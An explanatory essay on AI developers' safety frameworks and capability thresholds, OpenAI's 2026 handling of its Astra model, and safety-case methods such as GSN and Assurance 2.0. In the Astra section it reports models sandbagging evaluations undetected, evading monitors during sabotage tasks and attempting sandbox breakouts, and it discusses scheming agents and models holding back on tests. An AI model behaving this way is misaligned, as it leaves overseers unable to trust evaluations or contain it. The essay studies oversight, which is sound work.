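A rule can bind only if people can tell when it applies, and Anthropic has struggled to write such a rule for automated AI research. Anthropic would consider the threshold crossed in either of two situations. In the first, its models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. If the staff cost $400 million a year (an invented figure), models that could do all their work for $2 billion or less would count. The factor of five is clear enough, but Anthropic won't replace its researchers just to test whether the models can do their work, so somebody has to estimate this from other tests and from the work the models already do.

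The second situation is a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect, and also twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. In Anthropic's example, developers ordinarily use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, which is a scaleup of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in a single year. An 18-fold scaleup in a year, though twice the usual ninefold, is only about 1.3 times the normal rate (ln 18 ÷ ln 9 ≈ 1.3).

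Anthropic sets a demanding standard for the size of the acceleration but a lenient one for its cause. It need only be "plausible" that automation, rather than more staff or more chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that further acceleration is likely to follow. Doubt about the cause therefore makes it easier to conclude that the threshold has been crossed, whereas doubt about the size makes it harder.

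In February Anthropic used a simpler test, which was whether a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. It has revised the threshold twice since then. Under the July revision, an AI speed-up doesn't count if something else cancels it. Suppose a chip shortage would hold progress to a threefold scale-up a year, and AI brings it back up to ninefold. AI has doubled the rate of progress, since two threefold scale-ups make a ninefold one, but overall progress is no faster than before, so Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. It reasons that progress may well stay steady if the slowdown keeps cancelling the speed-up, whereas it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. It also admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". These details already matter, because METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed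 the company's early-warning threshold for research.

Anthropic changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons even more. In February, a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, to make and use weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Since May, a model has met it only if it can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. This means that a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes could do the whole job with the model, but would have needed one of a few hundred world-leading specialists if it had only the AI models of 2023.

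The new test is narrower in one respect. A model that cut such a team's work from six years to two, but left it dependent on a specialist, would arguably have counted as a significant help under the old test but would not count as a substitute under the new one. The new test is also broader, because Anthropic lowered the scale of harm from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable or worse. A model that replaced the specialist for a weapon capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 would cross the new threshold but might not have crossed the old one. The comparison with 2023 also keeps the standard from weakening as AI tools become ordinary. Whether the revision loosens the standard therefore depends on the model Anthropic is assessing.

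In its changelog, Anthropic gives only one reason for the change, that the new wording will "better track the threat model of concern". It does not mention any model that would have been judged differently under the new wording. Mowshowitz considers scarce expertise a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic will consider only that scenario.

Google DeepMind made its thresholds less specific between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Version 2.0 had a threshold for AI that substantially accelerates machine-learning research, for example to twice the 2020 to 2024 rate. Version 3.0 compares the acceleration with "historical rates" and gives no figure or dates. Google DeepMind also merged two cyber thresholds that had numerical benchmarks into one definition. It calls its thresholds for misaligned models exploratory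 and attaches no limit on acceptable risk to them.

OpenAI kept a numerical threshold for self-improvement. A model reaches Critical, the higher of the two levels in OpenAI's framework, if it brings about a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and can sustain this pace for several months. That might mean a new generation every four weeks. A number makes disputes easier to settle, but choosing it was also a judgment call. OpenAI's threshold is a fivefold acceleration, while Anthropic's is twofold. If normal progress is a ninefold scale-up per year, which is Anthropic's baseline, a year at five times that rate would be a scale-up of 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold. The comparison is rough because the two companies measure progress differently.

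OpenAI calls its number a lagging indicator, and the acceleration will have been under way for months before anyone can confirm that number. Its leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", for which it gives no number.

Some companies also put numbers on the harm they want to prevent. xAI's figure is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. None of these definitions includes a probability, so a reader cannot tell what chance of disaster each company would accept.

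Even the more specific thresholds depend on words that someone has to interpret:

| Threshold | Fixed in advance | Left to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated research (substitution) | Cost within a factor of five | Whether models could "fully substitute" for people who are still at work |
| Anthropic, automated research (doubling) | Two years' progress in one | What rate to expect without AI; what is "plausible" or "substantially attributable" |
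| Anthropic, novel weapons | Comparison with 2023 models; harm on the scale of COVID-19 | "Functionally substitute"; "well-resourced"; "world-leading" |
| OpenAI, Critical self-improvement | One-fifth of the time taken in 2024 | What counts as a generation; "superhuman" |
| OpenAI, Critical cybersecurity | No human intervention | "Many"; "hardened"; "critical"; "novel" |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, machine-learning research | Nothing numerical | "Substantially accelerating"; which historical rates |

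### Who has the last word

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer interpret these words. They also propose any changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The two people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold can therefore propose rewording that threshold.

At OpenAI, staff report test results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. OpenAI sets pass marks for some tests in advance, but a score above the mark is not decisive, because the company makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. The group then sends a recommendation to the chief executive or a delegate, who makes the final decision and can act without the group. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

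Under its newer governance framework, OpenAI also documents why it considers a model's risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification. An outsider would learn a lot from such a document, but OpenAI promises only to publish details of its assessments.

Google DeepMind named three internal councils in version 2.0 of its framework and replaced them in version 3.0 with an "appropriate governance function". Someone who wants to challenge a decision cannot tell from version 3.0 who made it.

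### How twelve companies scored

In 2025 researchers from SaferAI, a nonprofit, scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* groups the criteria into four equally weighted parts, covering how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the process. The researchers rated each framework from 0 to 100 percent on every criterion, and two other researchers checked the scores for consistency.

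Anthropic came first with 34 percent and OpenAI second with 33. Google DeepMind scored 20, the median was 18 and Cohere came last with 8. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the scores are low partly because companies have not adopted practices that others already use.

Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. Eight of the twelve scored 10 percent or less on numerical risk thresholds. None scored above 50 percent for a clear policy of halting development when safeguards fall short.

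xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places between February and August 2025. It also dropped the specific capability thresholds in its draft. In July, between the two versions, it had released Grok 4, whose results on cyber evaluations exceeded the draft's thresholds. Nobody outside xAI can tell whether the company removed the thresholds because it had set them badly or because its model had passed them.

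But these scores are not independent support for fixed rules, because the researchers gave firm commitments more credit than discretionary ones. A company that prefers to decide case by case would score poorly however well it decided. The researchers graded only what companies had written, so a strict promise that a company ignores would score higher than a vague one it keeps. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third. The researchers assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, before the company dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. They conclude that current frameworks work better for companies' own learning than for holding companies to account.

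California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but it may also encourage them to word those promises vaguely, for example by writing "may" instead of "will".

### The Astra decision

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply one of its strictest rules to a real model. Under its 2025 framework, if a model reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

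On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached this level. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and some expert assessments. The announcement defined the threshold and listed precautions, but it did not include scores, test names or the experts' findings, so readers had to take the conclusion on trust.

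Under a "cannot rule out" standard, the developer has to show that a model is below the threshold. Alder passed its first model on an unclear result, which OpenAI's approach would count as a crossing. OpenAI's governance framework explains that the company has previously treated models as over a threshold without direct evidence that they were, and that some tests can help to rule out a crossing but cannot establish one. Many results do neither, and the burden of proof determines what happens to those models.

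Applying the phrase still requires some judgment. Nobody can rule anything out completely, so OpenAI must have had some tolerable chance of a crossing in mind, perhaps 1 percent or perhaps 20, but it did not publish one.

OpenAI's next actions match the halt rule only loosely. It paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and let the rest continue. By August 18 it had also completed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release. Many Astra jobs and its largest planned training run were still on hold, while smaller runs went ahead. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28.

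Whether this broke the rule depends on how one reads it. The rule may not yet have applied on August 7, because OpenAI had only failed to rule out a crossing. "Halt" may allow smaller runs. Or the new security requirements may have been the Critical standard, in which case OpenAI could continue once it had specified them. OpenAI does not mention the rule or explain which reading it followed in its posts of August 7, August 18 and September 1. OpenAI says it had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and on August 18 it was still promising a revision.

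A defender of discretion could say that OpenAI behaved sensibly. A complete halt would have stopped both the tests OpenAI needed to understand the model and the safety research it was moving to the new secure systems first. Someone who agrees with Mowshowitz could answer that a halt rule exists to stop a company from reasoning its way to a partial halt.

OpenAI published the evidence on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026), which concluded that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Since the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days (previously unknown flaws) during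 the test. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer, and went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system.

This is strong evidence of skill, but the threshold requires exploits in "many" critical systems, and OpenAI's post covers only a browser engine, a browser and an operating system. The threshold also excludes human intervention, and OpenAI does not explain how much the experts guided the model. OpenAI still judged that the results were enough. The loose wording allowed the more cautious answer here, and few people are likely to object, but a company with other priorities could have used the same wording to reach the opposite answer from the same tests.

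OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and kept the Critical classification. The framework allows the release of a Critical model if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI reported that, in a test of attempts to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding security systems in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none. Filters and monitoring add protection, and at first only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced hacking work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work.

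OpenAI did not publish a pass mark for any of these results. It also published results that pointed the other way. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection and could sometimes get past the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI weighed this against evidence that Astra respected restrictions better than its predecessor. OpenAI used a fixed threshold to classify the model but relied on judgment when deciding to release it.

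### What would settle the dispute

Both sides argue from a few cases. A log of every time a company's decision differed from its written rule would let them count such cases. Each entry would need to include what the rule's plain wording required, what the company did, and what people learned afterwards.

In several public cases, a fixed rule and the developer's own judgment may have led to different decisions. Anthropic's old rule on self-replication would have required safeguards that the company came to think unnecessary. Grok 4 would have triggered xAI's draft thresholds. OpenAI's halt rule, read literally, would have stopped more of the work on Astra. In the Hugging Face incident, however, OpenAI's judgment was stricter than its rule, since it paused training when no threshold required it to.

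Catastrophes are too rare to show whether case-by-case decisions or fixed rules work better. If companies overrode their rules ten times and no catastrophe followed, the chance of one could still be as high as 26 percent per override, because even at that rate, ten overrides in a row would be safe about 5 percent of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The log would have to include smaller outcomes, such as incidents, safeguards that someone later broke and abilities that testers had missed.

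The direction of the changes may be more informative. Companies that depart from their rules because they have learned something should sometimes tighten them and sometimes loosen them, while companies responding to pressure to release will mostly loosen them, and mostly shortly before a launch. Anthropic's changelog is mixed. Since 2024 the company has added thresholds for AI research and for help to state weapons programmes, but it has also excluded some insiders from the threats that its security must withstand and given up its promise to pause alone. Even a clear pattern of loosening would not prove bad faith, because a company that starts with strict rules while it knows little might honestly relax most of them later.

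A company could also tighten a rule at once but apply a looser one only to models it has not yet begun to test. Alder's engineer could then remove the outdated challenge for the next model, but not for the one awaiting release. OpenAI already has conditions for one kind of loosening. If another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided that it judges that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change and stays more protective than the other developer. OpenAI would still judge the risk itself, but outsiders would at least know that it had changed the rule.

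## The case for writing every inference down as a claim that can be challenged

Since 1965, Britain's nuclear regulators have set safety goals and let operators choose how to meet them, but operators must argue in writing, in a safety case, that their choices are safe. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces this arrangement to the Windscale fire of 1957. It was adopted because the people who build and run a fast-changing technology were thought best placed to make it safe, while detailed rules tend to lag behind. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing did so after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, which killed 72 people.

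The arrangement works only if somebody can challenge the operator's argument. An inspector who disagrees with a long prose report first has to work out which sentences the conclusion depends on. Safety engineers therefore break the argument into separate, labelled claims and draw the connections between them. If a critic rejects one claim, everyone can see which conclusions depend on it.

### Goal Structuring Notation

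Tim Kelly set out the best-known way of drawing such arguments, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in a 1999 doctoral thesis at the University of York. By 2014 about three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in GSN, according to Feakins and colleagues. The notation has six main elements:

| Element | Shape | What the author writes in it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim that is either true or false |
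| Strategy | Parallelogram | The way of getting from a goal to smaller goals, such as taking each type of attacker in turn |
| Solution | Circle | A pointer to evidence, such as a test log |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Definitions and conditions, such as the model version |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | A statement the author relies on without supporting it |
| Justification | Oval marked "J" | The reason for choosing a particular goal or strategy |

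Arrows with solid heads run from a goal to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run to context, assumptions and justifications. A small diamond under a goal means the author has not supported it yet. A solution, drawn as a circle, only points to data. Alder, the invented developer whose model solved 27 of 50 hacking challenges, could cite its test log as a solution, but "The model is a poor hacker" needs its own goal because it is a claim about what the log means.

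The part of Alder's argument about the model's ability looks like this in GSN, with indentation in place of arrows:

- Goal 1: The model cannot give an untrained person the help they would need to attack a water company or a power grid.
  - Context 1: "The model" is the version Alder will release. "Untrained" means having no work or study in computer security.
  - Strategy 1: Show that the model lacks skills that such an attack requires.
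    - Justification 1: A test on a real water company would be dangerous and illegal.
    - Assumption 1: If the model lacks a skill when it works alone, an untrained person using the model lacks it too.
    - Goal 2: The model lacks those skills.
      - Context 2: "Lacks" means solving fewer than 30 of the 50 challenges.
      - Assumption 2: Nobody will get better results from the model than Alder's testers did.
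      - Solution 1: The test log, with 27 challenges solved.

Neither assumption was in Alder's system card. The first is doubtful, because the challenges test the model alone, but the threat is a person working with the model. Someone with no training might talk an employee into giving up a password and leave the rest to the model.

Drawing the argument also gives Alder's volunteer trial more weight. The volunteers did better with the model's help than without it, but Alder had set the trial aside as too small to outweigh the test. Nobody worked with the model during the test, so the test has no bearing on Assumption 1. The trial is Alder's only evidence on that assumption, and it suggests that the assumption is false.

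A critic can check the second assumption more easily by rerunning the challenges with a larger token budget. If the model then solves 30, Goal 2 fails and Goal 1 loses its support.

Someone had to stop at each arrow and ask what else would have to be true, because drawing the boxes did not in itself uncover these assumptions. A hurried author could draw the same argument without the ovals, and the diagram would look just as tidy.

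### Claims, arguments and evidence

The main alternative, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), has only three basic elements. A claim is a statement that someone could dispute, evidence is the data, and an argument explains why the evidence or the smaller claims below justify the claim above. GSN lets an author draw an arrow straight from a goal to a solution, as in the step from Goal 2 to the test log, but CAE requires an argument between them. Alder would need to finish a sentence such as "Solving fewer than 30 of these challenges shows a lack of the necessary skills because ...", which it could not do without explaining where the pass mark came from.

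Goemans and colleagues wrote their template for cyberattacks in Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) notation. Feakins and colleagues object that its claim about novel attacks lacks an argument linking the evidence to the claim. The worked example by Feakins and colleagues uses Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), and its lowest goals rest directly on evidence, as the notation allows, so a reader has to supply the reasoning there too.

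### Defeaters and confidence

An assumption records what the author relies on, while a defeater is a reason the author might be wrong. A critic of Alder might say that an amateur has already broken into a power company with a weaker model, which would contradict Goal 1. The critic might also say that the log comes from an earlier version of the model, or that the model recognised the test and held back, so its low score does not show a lack of skill. Alder can refute each defeater, change its argument, or accept the doubt as part of the residual risk. A refutation can also have defeaters.

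Many prose reports discuss limitations in a paragraph near the end. A reader may learn there that "elicitation may have been incomplete" without learning whether this slightly weakens one conclusion or removes the basis for all of them. A defeater is attached to a specific step in the argument, so the reader can trace which conclusions it affects.

A confidence argument is a second argument about how far to trust a safety argument. Alder's safety argument would cite the test log, and its confidence argument would give reasons to trust the log, such as two people having checked it independently. Feakins and colleagues mark the points in their diagram where a claim needs a confidence argument. Without such marks, "we believe" can mean either near-certainty or a guess.

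Many small doubts can add up to a large one. Suppose Alder's conclusion needs ten claims to be true and its staff are 95 percent sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten claims hold is about 60 percent (0.95¹⁰). Depending on how the doubts overlap, it could be anywhere from 50 to 95 percent. A report that presented the ten claims one after another, each with good support, would make the conclusion seem much more certain. Safety engineers disagree about whether to calculate confidence at all. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed the proposed methods and showed that they could produce implausible results.

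### Assurance 2.0

In 2021, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby built defeaters and confidence into a stricter version of CAE called Assurance 2.0. They want the author's confidence to be "indefeasible", meaning the author has looked for doubts so thoroughly that no credible new information would change the decision. The author checks whether the argument holds together, looks for what could defeat it, and examines the doubts that remain.

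At each step the author also writes a side-claim, a condition that makes the conclusion follow logically from the claims below it. "The model lacks the skills" entails "the model cannot help an untrained person" only with something like Assumption 1 added. An author using GSN may forget to include that assumption. In Assurance 2.0 the step is invalid until the author states the assumption, and the author must then support it like any other claim.

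Assurance 2.0 also separates what a test measured from what the measurement is useful for, and the author has to judge how strongly the first supports the second. One way to judge this is to ask how much more likely the result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose harmless models score below Alder's pass mark 90 percent of the time, and dangerous ones do so 45 percent of the time because two million tokens are often too few. A score below the mark is then only twice as likely from a harmless model as from a dangerous one, and someone who was 80 percent sure beforehand that the model was harmless should now be 89 percent sure. If dangerous models scored below the mark only 9 percent of the time, the same person should be 98 percent sure. Readers can't tell from Alder's card which rate for dangerous models is closer to the truth.

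### Arguments that begin after the model exists

Feakins and colleagues argue that even a well-drawn argument comes too late if its author starts work when the model is finished. They point out that advocates recommend safety cases for AI because other industries have long used them. That recommendation fails if AI developers leave out the practices those industries rely on. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case early in development and keep revising it until they retire the system. The 2024 paper *Safety Cases*, which gave AI developers the standard form of the inability argument, concentrates on the decision to deploy.

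If a developer does not record the choices that shaped a model, tests on the finished model may not reveal them. For example, a company may have decided not to remove weapons-related documents from its training data, or to adopt a design that reasons in a form people cannot read. Feakins and colleagues sketch how a developer could document such choices. In their example, the training data includes material relevant to weapons and is too large to clean completely, so the developer uses human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because that method is imperfect, the developer adds deliberative alignment, in which the model learns to reason about safety rules before it answers. But human feedback can also make a model more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they want to hear, so a named "risk owner" has to decide whether to accept that side effect. A refusal rate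 in a system card would not show this trade-off.

Their example in GSN starts from the goal that a frontier AI system does not lead to a catastrophe. It covers two dangers, deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction, with separate arguments for development, deployment and the period after deployment. They also object to a proposal from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute to write a separate safety case for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), because a choice at one stage can undo a precaution at another.

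The criticism fits some of its targets better than others. Buhl and colleagues meant safety cases to inform decisions about development, including design, training and fine-tuning, as well as deployment. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues discuss this, though briefly. The York example is also only a sketch that uses published research as evidence, so it does not show how a company would keep such an argument up to date while training a real model.

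Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, doubts that the older methods can simply carry over. Long, a doctoral student in York's safety-assurance community, describes its usual first step, drawing a boundary around the system. If the boundary is too narrow, nobody deals with some of the risks, and if it is too wide, the designer has to answer for things beyond their control. The right boundary is hard to find for an AI agent that writes and runs programs on customers' computers. Engineers also usually assess harm from a system's intended use, while Alder's whole argument is about people who misuse the model. Long thinks that attempts to apply the methods to highly capable AI soon run into unsolved scientific problems about how such systems work. If so, a developer could draw every box correctly and still not know what evidence some of them need.

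### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI has since moved the argument to an earlier stage. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) sets out initial guidelines for reinforcement learning, the kind of training the company had partly paused in August. OpenAI believes structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier run of this kind. It treats a full safety case as a goal, and doubts that one can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges with each increase in capability.

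The documentation covers three kinds of protection: training that discourages misaligned behaviour, sandboxes that confine the model, and live monitoring. The journalist Bu Shuqing described the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Once the safety case is complete, a member of another team looks for flaws in it, independently assesses the risk, and writes a "dissent report" with the findings. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, training pauses automatically. A new problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, also sets off a plan to pause every affected run.

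A dissent report serves much the same purpose as a list of defeaters, with the advantage that its writer did not write the argument. An individual veto also means that a reviewer who objects doesn't have to persuade the others. If each of three reviewers independently has a 40 percent chance of spotting a fatal flaw, at least one will spot it 78 percent of the time, but a majority will do so only 35 percent of the time. Individual vetoes also produce more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to one sound run in ten, individual vetoes will stop 27 percent of sound runs, compared with about 3 percent under majority rule. In practice, the reviewers will often miss the same flaw because they are all reading the same document.

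OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice internally when it published them. Under the guidelines as Bu describes them, internal oversight bodies can see the safety cases, auditors get enough access to verify those cases, and the public learns the findings of investigations into serious incidents. So an outsider would have to rely on the auditors to know whether the training team had answered a dissent report well.

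### Whether the person who signs understands the argument

A chief executive can approve a careful safety case without understanding it. Engineers used to take a good safety case as evidence that its authors, at least, understood the system. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that this inference is now weaker because developers are working faster and with less scrutiny, and because AI can write a coherent document that no human has thought through.

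The study, from August, proposes two additions to a safety case. The first, an "Understanding Basis", explains why the available understanding is good enough for the decision. The people who write it check that the argument is coherent, that facts support it, and that it either agrees with outside sources or explains why it doesn't. They also list its "felicitous falsehoods", the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for simplifications that are untrue but close enough to be useful. Alder's statistics, for example, treat 50 challenges as independent even though several may depend on the same trick. They must then argue that each simplification is true enough for this decision.

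The second addition is a "Personal Understanding Statement" by the decision-maker, which covers the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision itself, and the choice to frame the decision that way. For each of these four, the decision-maker must show that they can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise, which makes 20 abilities in total. An assessor might ask Alder's chief executive to predict what would happen to the score if the token budget doubled, and to say which claim would fail first if the prediction were wrong. The decision-maker also lists what they do not understand and whether it matters. Even vague unease counts as a reason to look for a defeater.

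Barrett and colleagues tried the method on RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants an AI coding agent to write code for its products, but the agent might be scheming. The researchers role-played the decision, starting from Google DeepMind's published safety case on scheming. They found that the method changed the plan as well as describing it. For example, they withdrew a justification for human oversight that they had inherited, and they raised three timing problems with a claim about taking the agent down. The company might respond too slowly after detecting a problem, the agent might become more capable while the claim was still supposed to hold, and some of the agent's code might already be in robots sold to customers.

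The researchers devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but did not try them on anyone, so nobody knows whether the tests can distinguish a chief executive who understands the argument from one who has rehearsed the answers. RobotCorp is also easy to study because it has no launch date and no executive who resents being tested. Bloomfield, who devised the provisional method, helped assess it. The team also applied the method to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, where direct measurements are scarce and more depends on theory. They found the method usable there as well, but this trial did not involve a real decision-maker either.

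### Paperwork and confirmation bias

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that it was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. The people who produced it assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the work became a box-ticking exercise. BAE Systems, which drew up the safety case, left many hazards unresolved, and Haddon-Cave found that it had not clearly told its customer how many.

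Recording open problems is little use if nobody with authority looks at the record. Habli and colleagues reply that a safety case should be a way of thinking about safety throughout a project, and that it turns into bureaucracy when people adopt the document without the thinking. This fairly describes what went wrong, but it doesn't help outsiders much, because they can inspect a document much more easily than a company's habits of thought.

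Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that supports them and explain away the rest. This confirmation bias can affect even diligent authors. In 2011 she recommended that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe instead. Defeaters and dissent reports partly address this problem, but an author who chooses the defeaters for their own argument can pick ones that are easy to refute.

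Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has a similar worry about AI developers. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), Greenblatt predicts that writing a safety case would harm researchers' reasoning, because their task would be to argue that a model is safe. The effect would be worse in a company that was going to proceed anyway and wanted to look good. Greenblatt would prefer companies to publish a risk report of the important evidence on both sides, including incidents, broken commitments and interviews with staff. The report would not need to state a level of risk. Ideally, people with no financial ties to the company would write it.

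Greenblatt also sets out the main counterargument, which concerns the burden of proof. Evidence about powerful AI will probably be sparse, and companies can avoid looking for bad news. Sparse evidence is a reason to stop if developers must show that their models are safe, but it seems to allow them to continue if stopping requires compelling evidence of danger. Greenblatt agrees that the burden belongs on developers, but expects an emphasis on safety cases to produce bad ones, and doubts that pointing out their flaws would be enough to stop anyone. On this view, companies should admit when they can no longer argue convincingly for safety, and might include a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise.

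A commenter on Redwood Research's blog doubted that the name would make much difference, since researchers who would leave an extreme danger out of a safety case would probably leave it out of a risk report too. Feakins and colleagues think Greenblatt is really objecting to badly made safety cases, because a proper one collects evidence about risk throughout development. They also note that Haddon-Cave made a similar proposal to replace safety cases with "risk cases", which the Ministry of Defence rejected.

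The two approaches differ mainly over who writes the case and what happens if it fails. Greenblatt's interviews and incident records could supply the evidence for an argument in GSN, and the diagram would show which parts of the argument each incident weakens. But if the company will release the model whatever the diagram shows, its staff have little reason to include the damaging parts.

### How little anyone has tested this

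Experience in other industries does not show that structured arguments help reviewers find mistakes. Habli and colleagues report critics' complaint that regulating through safety cases lacks robust supporting evidence, and they accept that industries adopt safety cases because the idea looks sensible. Their admission carries some weight because they advocate the method, and Ibrahim Habli also co-wrote the York critique. Accident records cannot easily settle the question, because industries that use safety cases also have inspectors, licences and criminal law.

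An experiment on reviewers would be fairly cheap. Researchers could plant ten flaws in a safety argument, write it once as prose and once as a GSN diagram, and give each reviewer one version at random with the same time limit. If reviewers found half the flaws in the prose and two-thirds in the diagram, the researchers would need about 13 reviewers per format, or 130 chances to find a flaw, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. They would need more if reviewers differed greatly in skill. They should also count false alarms. Both versions should omit some assumptions, because a diagram that helps people check what is written may make them less likely to notice what is missing.

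To test Greenblatt's worry, researchers would need a different experiment, with authors as the subjects. They would give every team the same test logs and incident records, ask half the teams for a safety case and half for a risk report, and then measure how much of the damaging evidence each team included.

### Where the justifications stop

Nobody can write down every inference. Lewis Carroll illustrated this in 1895 with a story in which a tortoise accepts two premises but refuses the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles adds a third premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise accepts this too, then asks for a fourth premise to connect the first three to the conclusion. Achilles never gets the tortoise to accept the conclusion, because every rule he writes down needs another rule for applying it.

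Safety engineers face a practical version of the same regress. If every claim needs three others to support it, an argument five levels deep has 243 claims at the bottom and 364 in all, and each of the 243 still depends on something. Few people will read such a document closely, and an important judgment could go unnoticed in it as easily as in prose.

Prose arguments also have to stop somewhere, usually without marking where. In GSN the author can mark the stopping points as assumptions, or with a diamond if there is more work to do. The author still has to choose which claims to develop. A reasonable rule is to develop a claim further if an informed critic would doubt it and if being wrong about it would change the decision. Alder needs to support the assumption that an untrained person with the model is no more skilled than the model alone, but it does not need to prove that its computer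 can count to 27. Bloomfield and Rushby's test, that no credible new information would change the decision, is similar, although someone has to judge what is credible.

Some chains of reasoning end in a value judgment, such as the choice of a yearly limit of one in ten million in the illustrative safety case by Buhl and colleagues. An engineer can put that number in a context box and show which conclusions depend on it, but has no special authority to choose it over one in a million.

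## The case for letting people outside the company decide what risk is acceptable

Anyone who chooses between a risk limit of one in a million and one in ten million is deciding how much a mistake would matter. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) argued that scientists make this kind of choice whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Someone certifying that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison should be much surer than someone certifying a batch of belt buckles, because a faulty buckle rarely hurts anyone.

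Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Rudner also gave a more serious example. He wanted to know how confident the Manhattan Project scientists had been, before they set off the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had thought that was enough. He wondered "whether the problem in this form was brought to consciousness at all".

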